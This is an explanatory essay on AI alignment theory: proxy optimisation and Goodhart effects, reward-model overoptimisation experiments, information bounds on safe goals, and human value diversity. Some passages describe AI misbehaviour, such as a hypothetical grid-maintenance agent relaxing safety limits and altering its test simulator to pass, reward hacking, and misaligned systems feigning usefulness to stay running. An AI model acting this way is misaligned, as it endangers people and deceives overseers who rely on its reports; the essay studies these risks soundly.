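Two attributes are enough to see what happens. Let r be revenue and w well-being, with a budget of r + w ≤ 10, and let the true value be

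10 − 2⁻ʳ − 2⁻ʷ.

Each extra unit of revenue (r) or well-being (w) adds half as much true value as the one before, and each unit lost removes twice as much as the one before. The system starts with r = 0 and w = 10, for a true value of about 9.0. It is told to maximise revenue, and at first this helps, with the true value peaking at 9.94 when r = 5 and w = 5. At r = 10 and w = 0 it is back to 9.0. If well-being can go below zero, the system keeps trading it for revenue. The true value is −22 at r = 15 and w = −5, and −1,014 at r = 20 and w = −10.

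Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute its goal omits ends up at the lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its goal includes. They also prove that optimisation will eventually push true value below any given level, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough and that no attribute can increase without limit while true value stays above a fixed level.

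The last condition rules out some simple cases. If the true value were r + w, the system could move units from well-being to revenue forever without changing it. The disaster in the example happens because each further unit of well-being lost does more harm than the last, and because nothing stops w from falling. If a law kept w from falling below 0, the final loss would be less than one point.

A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post found the result unsurprising and perhaps misleading, because the model assumes that improving one attribute always uses up resources that others need. In reality, some changes improve several attributes at once. This objection is strongest for a system that optimises mildly, since it may never run out of such changes. A system that optimises hard will use them up and then have to make trade-offs. Even then, it may preserve an attribute left out of its goal if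 that attribute helps achieve the goal. For example, a recommender that maximises revenue over many years has some reason to keep its users well enough to come back, but only to the extent that this increases revenue.

### A geometric account

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of its coordinates, so each reward function has a direction in which reward increases fastest. The distance between a proxy and the true reward is then the angle between their directions, which is one of the STARC metrics.

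Consider the same geometry for a gardening robot that has 12 hours to work. Planting a bed takes two hours and weeding one takes an hour. The owner cares only about planting, but her reward function gives one point for each bed planted or weeded. If x is the number of beds weeded and y the number planted, the true direction is (0, 1) and the proxy direction is (1, 1), so the angle between them is 45 degrees. The robot can choose any x and y with x + 2y ≤ 12.

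A robot that starts idle and moves in the proxy direction does more of both jobs until it runs out of time, with four beds planted and four weeded. To increase its reward further, it has to move along the edge of the shape, planting one fewer bed for every two more it weeds. It ends with twelve beds weeded and none planted. The true value rises from 0 to 4 and then falls back to 0, although the best possible is 6.

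If the owner gives three points for planting and one for weeding, the angle is about 18 degrees. The robot reaches the edge with about 5.1 beds planted, then moves along it the other way until six beds are planted and none weeded. The true value never falls. The outcome changes at about 27 degrees, where the reward for planting is exactly twice the reward for weeding. Below this angle the error in the reward is harmless, but above it a robot that optimises fully loses all the true value.

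The geometry also suggests a rule for when to stop. Suppose the owner doesn't know the true direction but knows that it is within some angle θ of the proxy. Then no move within 90° − θ of the proxy direction can reduce the true value, and the robot can stop once no such move is available. Karwowski and colleagues prove that their early-stopping method, which is based on this geometry, avoids the fall in true value. In the 45-degree example, the robot would stop with four beds planted. In the 18-degree example, it would stop at 5.1 because the owner can't rule out a true reward that the last move would reduce, even though carrying on would have been safe. The rule gives up some value to provide its guarantee, and it only works if somebody can put a limit on the angle.

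To see how common the effect is, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments, including grids, random worlds of up to 512 states and branching trees. In each, they drew a true reward and an unrelated one at random and mixed them in different proportions to make ten proxies. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. The effect was less severe for agents that gave little weight to later rewards.

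The 19.3% figure includes drops of any size and depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards, so it doesn't estimate the chance that a real training run will go wrong. It does show that the effect can occur without an adversary or a specially designed flaw. In about four-fifths of cases there was no drop even at the highest pressure tested, so an imperfect proxy often does no such harm.

### Measurements on reward models

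The best-known experiment on language models is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Measuring true quality would have required people to rate an enormous number of replies, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model instead. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised language models against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

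They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. Under both methods the gold score tended to rise and then fall. With k for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted the change in the gold score with

k(α − βk) for best-of-n, and k(α − β log k) for reinforcement learning.

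The constants α and β differ between the methods and between reward models. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when k = 2.5 and falls to zero at k = 5. Karwowski and colleagues summarise the results as showing a smaller decline for larger reward models and for those trained on more data. This fits Grace's expectation that better training reduces the error, although a gold model can't reproduce the mistakes that human raters make.

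The medical model trained against a rubric in 2026 followed a similar course, though it declined only modestly after its peak. The effect therefore persists in newer training methods.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards given by two openly available reward models. They tested both models on 30,000 sequences of random text, and tested the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, on another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The rewards mostly followed a distribution close to a bell curve, though Starling's results for random text were ambiguous. Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for text with unusually high rewards. The highest reward they found was about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for the chat model's text. They could not rule out more extreme rewards among the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

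If the errors were light-tailed and independent of true value, more optimisation should have kept improving the gold score in the earlier experiment. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the decline is that the errors are not independent, because text that exploits a reward model tends to have features that people dislike. Alternatively, a better search might have found heavy tails, or OpenAI's reward models might have had them while the open ones didn't. Kwa and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

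### From reward models to trained goals

In all of these measurements, a training process optimises a model's replies against a reward model. Premise 3 is about a later stage, when the finished system optimises the world for its trained goal. A trained goal can't be queried the way a reward model can, so nobody knows the tail of its error or how that error depends on true value.

A commenter also objected to assuming by default that training resembles the selection in the tail model, since training favours some kinds of solution for reasons unrelated to their score. The reply was that nothing makes this bias point towards true value when the only signal is true value plus error, so developers would have to engineer it. The evidence offered was Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that overoptimisation proceeded at the same relative rate under reinforcement learning as under selection. That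 supports the comparison for reward models, but it provides little evidence about whether a trained system will search the world for extremes of its own goal, which Turner doubted.

The missing-attribute model comes closest to the argument for premise 3, because competition for resources causes real harm in it and it doesn't need an unusual distribution of errors. CoinRun suggests how training might leave an attribute out. The coin was missing from the trained goal, and something that people value could be missing in the same way if it never varied in the training examples.

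But giving something slightly too little weight in a goal does much less harm than leaving it out. In the recommender example, suppose the trained goal includes well-being but gives it half the proper weight. The system then chooses r = 5.5 and w = 4.5, and loses about 0.004 points of true value. It loses 0.9 points at a thousandth of the proper weight and about 31 at a millionth. The loss is unlimited only if well-being is left out altogether. The boredom example follows the same pattern. To get from a slightly wrong goal to a disaster in this model, a defender of premise 3 has to show that training gives almost no weight to something people care about, and that the system has enough power to reduce that thing far below its present level.

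## How much information a safe goal requires

Nobody can write down human preferences in full, so an AI system's goal captures only part of them. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a lower bound, in bits, on how much information about those preferences a designer must supply before a very capable system can safely optimise the resulting goal. If that bound is as large as they believe, training will almost always leave out something important. A defender of premise 3 still has to establish that it does.

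### What counts as a catastrophe

In this model, a designer gives an agent a proxy that scores outcomes. The agent learns how its environment works, then follows the policy with the highest expected proxy score. The true value of an outcome lies between −1 and 1 and doesn't depend on how the agent brought it about. Goals that depend only on outcomes are called consequentialist. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent explores, so she can't adapt it to what turns out to be possible.

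Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot controlled by a neural network with random weights will fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The "contemporary value" is the best expected value a policy can achieve with no information about the environment or people's preferences, so called because people keep roughly the world they already have.

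If the robot were superintelligent but its goal were a random neural network that turns camera images into scores, it would do everything in its power to produce high-scoring images, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours. The "primordial value" is the best expected value from optimising a goal chosen without information, and the researchers expect it to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value. Performance is catastrophic if its expected value falls below some threshold between the two.

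Their main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the utility company keeps its present service. Even random actions would do little harm, since it takes skill to get a code change accepted. Suppose the proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety limit. A capable agent therefore reduces outages by relaxing the limits, and it alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer can patch any loophole she knows about, but the researchers think there are too many to list in advance.

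This definition ignores the best possible future, so a system that only wastes an opportunity does not count as catastrophic. But it relies on a claim about what an agent with an arbitrary goal would do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call an earlier definition of this kind problematic for that reason and propose two other reference points. The first is the value if nobody deploys an agent. The second is the value of a course of events that is unrelated to human preferences and that a very short computer program could generate. In Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks, such a program might fill the world with air or with random blocks. Either would destroy the player's city, but neither would produce the city she would hate most. Performance halfway between the two reference points is "0.5-catastrophic". The new definition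 is clearer, but the theorem about information uses the old one.

### The lower bound

The theorem measures information by mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true preferences. If there were 1,024 equally likely sets of preferences and the proxy revealed which was right, the mutual information would be 10 bits. Theorem 1 states that an agent can reach the safety threshold t only if

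information ≥ (1/a) × D(t ‖ b).

Here a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance that a capable agent trying to produce it would succeed. The baseline term b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability t and the other with probability b:

D(t ‖ b) = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

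D grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, and the designer and agent share a numbered list of outcomes, the designer can point to a safe one with about 10 bits. The factor 1/a is roughly the number of safe outcomes she has to identify. She needs more than one because most outcomes are impossible and she doesn't know which. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, she needs a contingency plan with about a million safe outcomes.

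With t = 0.5, b = 0.001 and a = 0.000001,

D = 0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4.48 − 0.50 = 3.98 bits,

and a million times that is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That is roughly the size of a novel in plain text. A rater's choice between two replies conveys at most one bit, so developers who relied on such choices alone would need at least four million of them. This is a lot of work, but a large company could pay for it. Providing that much information wouldn't guarantee safety either, since the theorem gives only a minimum.

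### Why the bound holds

The researchers first prove the result for a simple case in which every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. Suppose each outcome is safe with probability 0.001, independently of the others, and attainable with probability one in a million. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Give each outcome a random label from one to a million, then draw one label. Only outcomes with that label are attainable.
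2. The designer fixed the proxy before the draw. For each label, the proxy has a favourite, which is the outcome it scores highest. The agent will produce the favourite for whichever label comes up.
3. For an expected value of 0.5, half of the million favourites must be safe on average.
4. A favourite chosen without information is safe with probability 0.001. Raising that to 0.5 takes at least 3.98 bits. (Identifying a safe outcome for half the labels costs about 5 bits per label, and the freedom to choose which half saves one.)
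5. Because the outcomes are independent, information about one label's outcomes reveals nothing about another's, so the costs add up to about 4 million bits.

The gap between the two kinds of ignorance comes from the researchers' assumption that a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random outcome. If 90% of random policies were safe, for example, an agent that knew nothing would be safe 90% of the time, while one that perfectly optimised an arbitrary goal would be safe one time in a thousand.

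The proof also shows that a proxy can misjudge any number of outcomes and still be safe, as long as enough of the outcomes it scores highest are safe. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, reach a much stricter requirement by counting every disagreement. They ask what share of states the proxy can score wrongly before it could lead a strong optimiser to the worst possible state. If scores run from 0 to 1 and people give no state a perfect score, one wrong score is enough, as in the earlier example of a goal that gave a perfect score to the worst of a million outcomes.

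The requirement is looser if people do consider some states perfect, because a disastrous proxy then has to underrate all of those as well. With 10,000 perfect states among a million, a proxy must be wrong about more than 10,000 states to guarantee the worst result. But these theorems show only that a disastrous proxy could pass the test, not how likely training is to produce one. Marklund and colleagues do calculate an average result, but to do so they have to assume a probability distribution over people's preferences.

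### From half a megabyte to a million terabytes

The minimum depends far more on attainability than on the baseline term. The table keeps the safety threshold at 0.5.

| Baseline term | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | one in a million | 0.5 megabytes |
| 10⁻⁶ | one in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | one in a million | 21 megabytes |
| 0.001 | one in a billion | 0.5 gigabytes |
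| 0.001 | one in 10¹⁸ | 500,000 terabytes |

Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures for the coding agent. An outcome here is the entire record of future requests, data and logs, and specifying one such record might take terabytes. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the contingency plan might need millions or billions of them, which would bring the total to at least a million terabytes.

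This estimate treats the bits needed to write out a record as the bits needed to identify a safe one. The two can be very different. If one record in a thousand is safe, pointing to a safe one takes about 10 bits, however long the records are. For D to reach a terabyte, the baseline term would have to be a decimal point followed by nearly five trillion zeros. It also includes half the standard deviation of the true value, so a standard deviation of just 0.01 would bring D below 3 bits. (The proof contains a sharper version without the standard deviation, but its baseline would have to be just as tiny.)

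Safe records might be that rare, since nearly every random terabyte of data is gibberish. But then most of the information would describe what a real log looks like, which the agent could learn from its environment without knowing anything about human values. The last row of the table provides the stronger argument for a prohibitive figure, because safe outcomes there are fairly common but any particular outcome is almost certainly unattainable.

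### Outcomes that resemble one another

Theorem 1 assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. If the agent learned that one record of the grid's operation was good, it would learn nothing about the value of a record that differed only in one sensor reading. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by dividing outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but the values of different groups are independent. The bound has the same form, except that a is now the chance that a capable agent can reach some outcome in the group.

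This could greatly reduce the requirement, because a group may be much easier to reach than any one of its members. Marklund and colleagues argue that it would make little difference. They consider a deterministic environment, where each outcome is either attainable or not, and assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. A group is then exactly as attainable as any one of its outcomes, so the factor of a million remains.

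They present this as an extreme form of the natural idea that similar outcomes are about equally attainable. But two lottery tickets have the same chance of winning without winning in the same draws. An agent that doesn't control the weather can't produce a particular record of a good day, down to the last sensor reading, but it may still be able to produce some record of a good day in any weather.

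Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one of them is attainable is 63%, so the factor 1/a falls from a million to 1.6, and the minimum falls from 4 million bits (half a megabyte) to about 6 bits. Full independence is also an extreme assumption, since a whole group may depend on a technology that turns out to be impossible. But the requirement could be anywhere between 6 bits and 4 million bits, and the paper argues only for the upper end.

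The theorem also assumes that people's preferences are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* gives reasons to doubt this. People have long been improving their surroundings, and they evolved to want things that Earth already had, such as oxygen. If good outcomes tend to be attainable, an arbitrary attainable outcome is better than the model implies. This matters less for a system capable enough to reach many outcomes that neither evolution nor human effort favoured.

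### What pretraining contributes

A language model learns a lot about what people want from pretraining text before anyone gives it a goal. One way to account for this is to count pretraining as part of the process that shapes the goal. The minimum amount of information stays the same, but some of it comes from human writing. In the theoretical model, all the information about preferences passes through the designer's message, so the message must be at least as long as the minimum. With pretraining, a short instruction such as "run the grid as its engineers would want" may be enough, because the system has already learned a lot about engineers.

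The other way is to start from what the system knows and ask how much is missing. But the independence assumption then fails, because a system that has read about blackouts expects nearly all of them to be bad. Theorem 1 therefore no longer gives a figure. For a rough idea, suppose the system can rule out most of the bad outcomes, and that a third of the outcomes left are safe, independently of one another. D falls from 3.98 bits to 0.085, and the minimum from half a megabyte to about 11 kilobytes. If half of the outcomes left are safe, the system needs no further information to reach the threshold of 0.5.

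*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* supports the first approach. It treats the probability distribution over preferences as the designer's uncertainty, on the grounds that any beliefs she builds into the agent are part of what she should be evaluating. She could in principle write out her preferences as a program, but until she does, she doesn't know what it would be. But she surely knows that a working grid is better than a blackout, so independence is doubtful on this reading as well.

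Pretraining therefore probably lowers the requirement a good deal, but a pretrained system doesn't necessarily have a safe goal. Its knowledge of people's wishes helps only if it becomes part of the goal that the system optimises. Extremal Goodhart is also a risk, because a perfect optimiser may choose an outcome unlike any that people have written about.

### Fixed goals and perfect optimisers

The bound applies to an agent that knows its environment completely and always finds the policy with the highest proxy score. A weaker agent may stay close to uninformed behaviour, which is harmless in this model. Another theorem in the paper shows that sufficiently limited optimisation can improve on uninformed behaviour with very little information.

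The argument also applies only if the goal is about outcomes alone. Designers can score actions instead, as they do when they train a system to imitate people. For example, the utility company could forbid any change to the safety limits, whatever the effect on outages. Marklund and colleagues see a drawback in giving up goals about outcomes, because such goals let a designer reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it herself.

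They claim their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, but their conclusion is more cautious. Developers often stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed parameters. Such a system isn't explicitly optimising a goal about outcomes, and they leave it to future work to establish when it is safe. Their theorem, like the experiments on reward models, is therefore better evidence about optimising a training signal than about what a trained system will do.

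The designer in the model can also communicate only once, before anyone knows what is attainable. This accounts for nearly all of the 4 million bits in the simple case, because she has to prepare for a million labels when only one will come up. If the agent could find out which label had come up and then consult her, about 4 bits would be enough. Marklund and colleagues propose a similar scheme in which the agent keeps updating its goal and asks the designer about outcomes it is unsure of. Her answers would help only if she could recognise a safe outcome from the agent's description, and in the hacked-sensor case she could not.

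## The range of human values as a standard for "close enough"

People want different things, and they have always had to live with others who disagreed with them. Grace uses this range of values as a standard for how accurate a trained goal needs to be. An AI system may be close enough if its values differ from a person's no more than other people's do. Marklund and colleagues instead treat people's preferences as a single set that a designer has to convey to a machine.

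### The argument from a region of values

Grace's argument has four steps:

1. People would probably still differ somewhat in their values after reflecting for as long as they liked.
2. Human values therefore fill a region of the space of possible values.
3. Without AI, other people's values would decide most of the long-run future.
4. If an AI system's values lie within the region, a future that it controls is no worse in expectation, by a given person's values, than the future she would have got anyway.

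So some error is tolerable, and one standard for how much is the range of human values. If all went well, someone told of a powerful system's intentions couldn't guess whether they were an AI's or a person's.

The fourth step of Grace's argument works only if AI values are distributed much as human values are. A system's values can't just fall somewhere in the human range, because that range includes the values of some very unpleasant people. Suppose a woman would give 60 points to a future ruled by any one of 90 people in a hundred, and 0 to a future ruled by any of the other ten. A randomly chosen ruler is worth 54 points to her on average. An AI system whose values match those of one of the ten is within the human range but worth 0 to her. She can expect 54 points only if the system is as likely as a random person to have any given set of human values.

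Even then, the AI might be a bigger gamble. If thousands of copies of one system run the world, they presumably all have the same values, so the woman has a 10% chance of getting nothing. When many people share power, the unpleasant 10% have only a tenth of the influence.

Grace admits that a person might still lose a great deal to an AI whose values fall within the human range. This would happen if a future shaped by that person's values were vastly better than one shaped by somebody else's, and if the person had expected to control a small part of the future and now got much less. Grace doubts that both conditions hold. If they do, she thinks people should worry about a more general problem than AI.

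The range of human values may also be wider than the differences between people suggest. The same person might reach different values after reflection depending on accidents, such as whom she talked to first. An AI system slightly misaligned with her might then have the same values that she could have reached through reflection.

The range of values that incentives can keep in line with what people want is wider still. Even particularly evil people mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable, because it isn't in their interests. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace describes control of the future in terms of how much thinking goes towards each goal. A misaligned system that has to do useful work so that people keep running it spends much of its effort on their goals, whatever its own long-term goals are.

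Grace concedes that this wider region is probably smaller for more capable creatures. Incentives also work only while somebody else has the power to reward or punish. They are therefore a reason to doubt premise 4, that a system could impose its choice on everyone, but they offer little reassurance about what a system with that power would do.

### Whether other people are any safer

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith applies the extremal Goodhart argument for fragility to people. As he states it, the argument covers any kind of difference in values, so it should apply to a neighbour's values as well as a machine's.

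Some people even want futures that Yudkowsky considers ruined. Carlsmith has friends who would be content to replay one perfect experience forever, or to enjoy pleasant feelings with no connection to reality. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends would destroy nearly everything of value if they could optimise the universe.

Moral theories also disagree in extreme cases. Carlsmith cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares them to train lines that share a track through the city and then split towards different towns. The theories all condemn stealing from the poor, because people built them to fit the same everyday judgements. At its extreme, one theory leads to a universe full of rats on heroin, and another leads to an eternity of hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Classical and negative utilitarians think in very similar ways, but classical utilitarians want as much happiness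 as possible and would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians want only to prevent suffering and would be satisfied if the universe were empty.

Reflection might not make people's values converge. Soares expects early AI minds to have many conflicting drives, and their eventual goals to depend on how they happen to resolve the conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that contact with reality corrects false beliefs but not unusual values. Carlsmith asks which part of this doesn't also apply to people. He accepts that people start out closer to one another than to an AI, since they have similar bodies, genes and upbringings. But nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to exempt people from the general argument.

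Someone who fully accepted the argument would trust nobody but herself with the future, and not even her later self, since reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion might change her values slightly. Carlsmith calls this outlook a deeper atheism than Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky has some faith in other people. Neither of them holds it, but Carlsmith argues that Yudkowsky's premises lead toward it unless somebody rejects one of them or adds another, such as a claim that people's values converge on reflection.

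### Accepting the conclusion or resisting it

Some readers accept it. In an online discussion of the essay *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, one commenter assigns zero value to giving part of the future to an average person's idealised values, the same as to giving it to a paperclip maximiser. Another doesn't trust even their present self with unlimited power, because power corrupts and because they know of no way to reflect well except among equals.

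On this view, AI is no longer a special case in its values, and the danger is that any one agent gets total power. Carlsmith finds this a useful way to see the problem. People have never had identical values, and they rely on checks and balances partly so that they never have to find out what each of them would do as a dictator. But Carlsmith doesn't find this view very comforting, since AI might upset those balances.

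A commenter thought the argument proved too much. If adding powerful agents with different values makes the world worse for a person, then ordinary population growth should too, yet the commenter doubted that anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than with 8 billion. The reply was that the argument concerns extreme optimisation, whereas in everyday life people's concerns overlap a lot. Hardly anyone wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and most people care about one another to some extent. This seems right, but it also means that how well people get along in everyday life is weak evidence about what they would do with the resources of a galaxy.

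A second option is to deny that value is fragile with respect to the differences between people's values. Carlsmith expects that a great many people would do far better with the future than a paperclip maximiser would. But if differences between people do little harm even under extreme optimisation, the general argument from extremal Goodhart fails as it stands. A pessimist about AI then needs a more specific reason to think that an AI's differences from humans would do more harm.

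Grace's critics argue that the differences among people resemble a small uniform error, meaning that even the largest gap on any outcome is small, whereas training produces a few enormous errors. This argument works well for hacked sensors, which nobody wants, but badly for Carlsmith's friends. If one of them values a universe of endlessly repeated bliss at 0.95 and Yudkowsky values it at 0.05, the uniform error between their values is at least 0.9. The argument therefore works only if people would also agree about extreme futures, at least after reflection.

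Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives reasons to doubt that they would. It compares people today to walkers who set out from the same spot and have gone only ten metres. The walkers are still close together, but this is little evidence of where they will be after a hundred miles. If two walkers' directions differ by 5 degrees, they are 87 centimetres apart after ten metres and 14 kilometres apart after a hundred miles.

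Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if there are no objective moral facts, nothing makes people's values converge again once they have diverged. Even two people who both ended up wanting the most happiness possible would have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently. If there are objective moral facts, people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs, but the truth might seem alien to them, and they might not want to act on it.

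A commenter in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay proposed a different reason for optimism about people, which is that a person may want others to get what they want. If Alice's values include Bob getting what he wants, then optimising hard for her values also serves his, even if the two have little else in common. This concern for others could be something that people share and a trained system might lack. But the commenter thought that only some people would keep it through reflection, and there is no obvious reason why an AI system couldn't have it too.

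### Futures with many agents

If nobody can be trusted with everything, it seems natural to share power among many agents. Carlsmith asks how much this would help someone whose values none of them holds. For example, many AI systems that want to make staples, drawing pins and other office supplies might trade peacefully and divide up the universe, but a person who sees no value in office supplies would be no better off than under a single paperclip maximiser.

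Suppose, using invented numbers, that each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing Maria's values, and that she sees no value in what agents with other values would do. Under a single ruler, she has a 0.1% chance of an ideal future. With a thousand equally powerful agents, the chance that at least one shares her values rises to 63%, but each controls only a thousandth of the resources. If value is proportional to resources, she can still expect only 0.1% of the ideal. But if a thousandth of the resources provides 90% of the ideal, she can expect at least 57% of it.

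Sharing power therefore helps Maria a lot if her values take few resources to satisfy and somebody powerful holds them. If nobody powerful holds them, it helps only if the agents act differently together than they would alone. Carlsmith has considered whether rivals might stop one another from going to extremes, or whether their interaction might produce something healthier than a set of private empires. He thinks the idea is worth exploring but has not found a convincing account of how it would work.

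Trade could make sharing much more valuable. Forethought imagines a group with fairly ordinary moral views and a smaller group that wants to maximize total wellbeing. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Sometimes the same resources can serve both sides. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might create a society whose members are very happy and very wise.

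The distance between two agents' values is a poor guide to how well they can share a future. For example, Annie and Bob might both value worship most but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie could probably strike a better deal with Claudia than with Bob, because nobody can devote the same act of worship to two rival gods.

Bargaining can also go wrong. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her some of his resources. An agent also needs something to bargain with. Carlsmith thinks that AI systems vastly more powerful than people and indifferent to them might make deals with one another and leave people out.

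For these reasons, the human future that Grace uses for comparison might not be very good. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5% to 10% of what it could be. His earlier estimate was below 1%, and he raised it largely because of arguments about convergence and trade. These are personal judgements, and they assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If he is right, an AI with human-like values could pass Grace's test and still fail to achieve most of that value, as people probably would too.

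### Scaling distance by human variation

Grace's standard requires a way to tell whether an AI system is within the human range, and ordinary distance can give the wrong answer. In an imaginary world, values vary along only two dimensions, which are how much people prefer tradition to novelty and how much they care whether the air stays breathable. People's positions on each dimension follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for tradition and 0.01 for air. An AI system is at 0 for tradition but is off by 0.5 for air.

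The AI is at a distance of 0.5 from a person at the centre of both curves. By this measure, it is closer to her than about 62% of people are, nearly all of whom are further away because of their views on tradition. But on the question of air, the AI is 50 standard deviations from the average, and nobody in this world has ever held a view remotely like its view.

The remedy is to divide each difference by the amount that people vary on that dimension. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences on tradition and air, then

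scaled distance = √((Δ₁/1)² + (Δ₂/0.01)²).

The AI system is now at a distance of 50, while a person who differs only on tradition, by 1.5, is at 1.5. Statisticians call this the Mahalanobis distance. The general version also accounts for correlations, for example if people who value tradition tend to value obedience too.

This scaling suits Grace's argument, which relies on the differences people already tolerate in one another. People are used to others who disagree with them about tradition, but they have never had a ruler who is half a unit off on breathable air, so human differences are no evidence that such an error is tolerable. The values people share therefore matter most in deciding whether a system is close enough, and they are easy to overlook because nobody argues about them. Most of Yudkowsky's examples were values of this kind, although Carlsmith's friends show that some are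 less widely shared than Yudkowsky assumed.

To be in the human range, a system has to get every shared value roughly right. Suppose there are 100 shared values and the system has a 99% chance of being within the range on each. If the errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of being within the range on all 100. At 99.9% for each value, that chance rises to 90%. Errors probably aren't independent, since a system that learned from human writing would tend to get related values right or wrong together.

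A large scaled distance can be harmless. Almost everyone dislikes the smell of rotten eggs, so an AI system that didn't mind it would be far outside the human range. A small scaled distance can also be dangerous, because people vary a good deal in how cruel they are, and a cruel system could fall within that range. Estimating regret also requires knowing how quickly value falls with each kind of error, as in Wentworth's hilltop model, and what the system has the power to change.

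### What surveys show

Psychologists have measured some of these differences. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, proposed ten types of value, based on the goals behind them, and tested the theory with 97 samples from 44 countries. The types are power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Some of them conflict, such as power and universalism, which are hard to pursue at the same time. *Values and economic performance across European welfare state regimes* defines power as status and control over people and resources, and universalism as concern for the welfare of all people and for nature.

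People who take the Schwartz Value Survey rate 56 or 57 items, such as equality, as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). *Individualism and Egalitarianism Can Kill*, a study of coronavirus deaths that uses the results, reports answers from 67,145 people in 68 countries. Schwartz gathered these answers between 1988 and 2002 from people who were easy to reach, including many teachers and students.

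Better samples exist for some countries. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three data sets that measured values differently. The first came from the Schwartz Value Survey, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries. The second came from another questionnaire, with representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries. The third came from the World Values Survey, with representative samples of 84,887 people in 62 countries. Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values come first, and they reject the strong claim that culture determines values.

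People's values vary much more within cultures than between them. In data from 144,857 workers in 31 language groups, language group explained between 7% and 17% of the variance in personal values. The rest was variation among people who spoke the same language, though some of that must be measurement error. If language group explains 10% of the variance, two people from different groups will typically differ about 5% more than two people from the same group.

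Country averages therefore hide most of the range of human values. For a similar reason, Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, recommend describing a culture by how many people have each set of priorities rather than by its average member. Grace's argument also needs the full distribution, because an AI system could match the average of every country and still combine values in a way that no real person does.

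These surveys are most useful for dimensions on which people plainly disagree, like tradition in the example above, and less useful for values that people share. Stimulation, which covers novelty and excitement, is the closest of Schwartz's ten types to Yudkowsky's example of boredom. But someone who rates novelty low as a guiding principle would presumably still object to living the same day forever.

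### Stated values and great power

People also answer these questions under ordinary conditions, and their answers may reveal little about what they would do with enormous power. Forethought points out that much of people's present agreement is about things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support a new hospital. Once everyone is healthy and rich, people have to decide what to use their health and wealth for, and these two may want very different lives.

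Social pressure also hides some disagreement. People who state very unusual moral views risk disapproval and may find it harder to trade or cooperate with others. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so the pressure seems to have changed what people believe as well as what they say. A person with absolute power would face much less such pressure.

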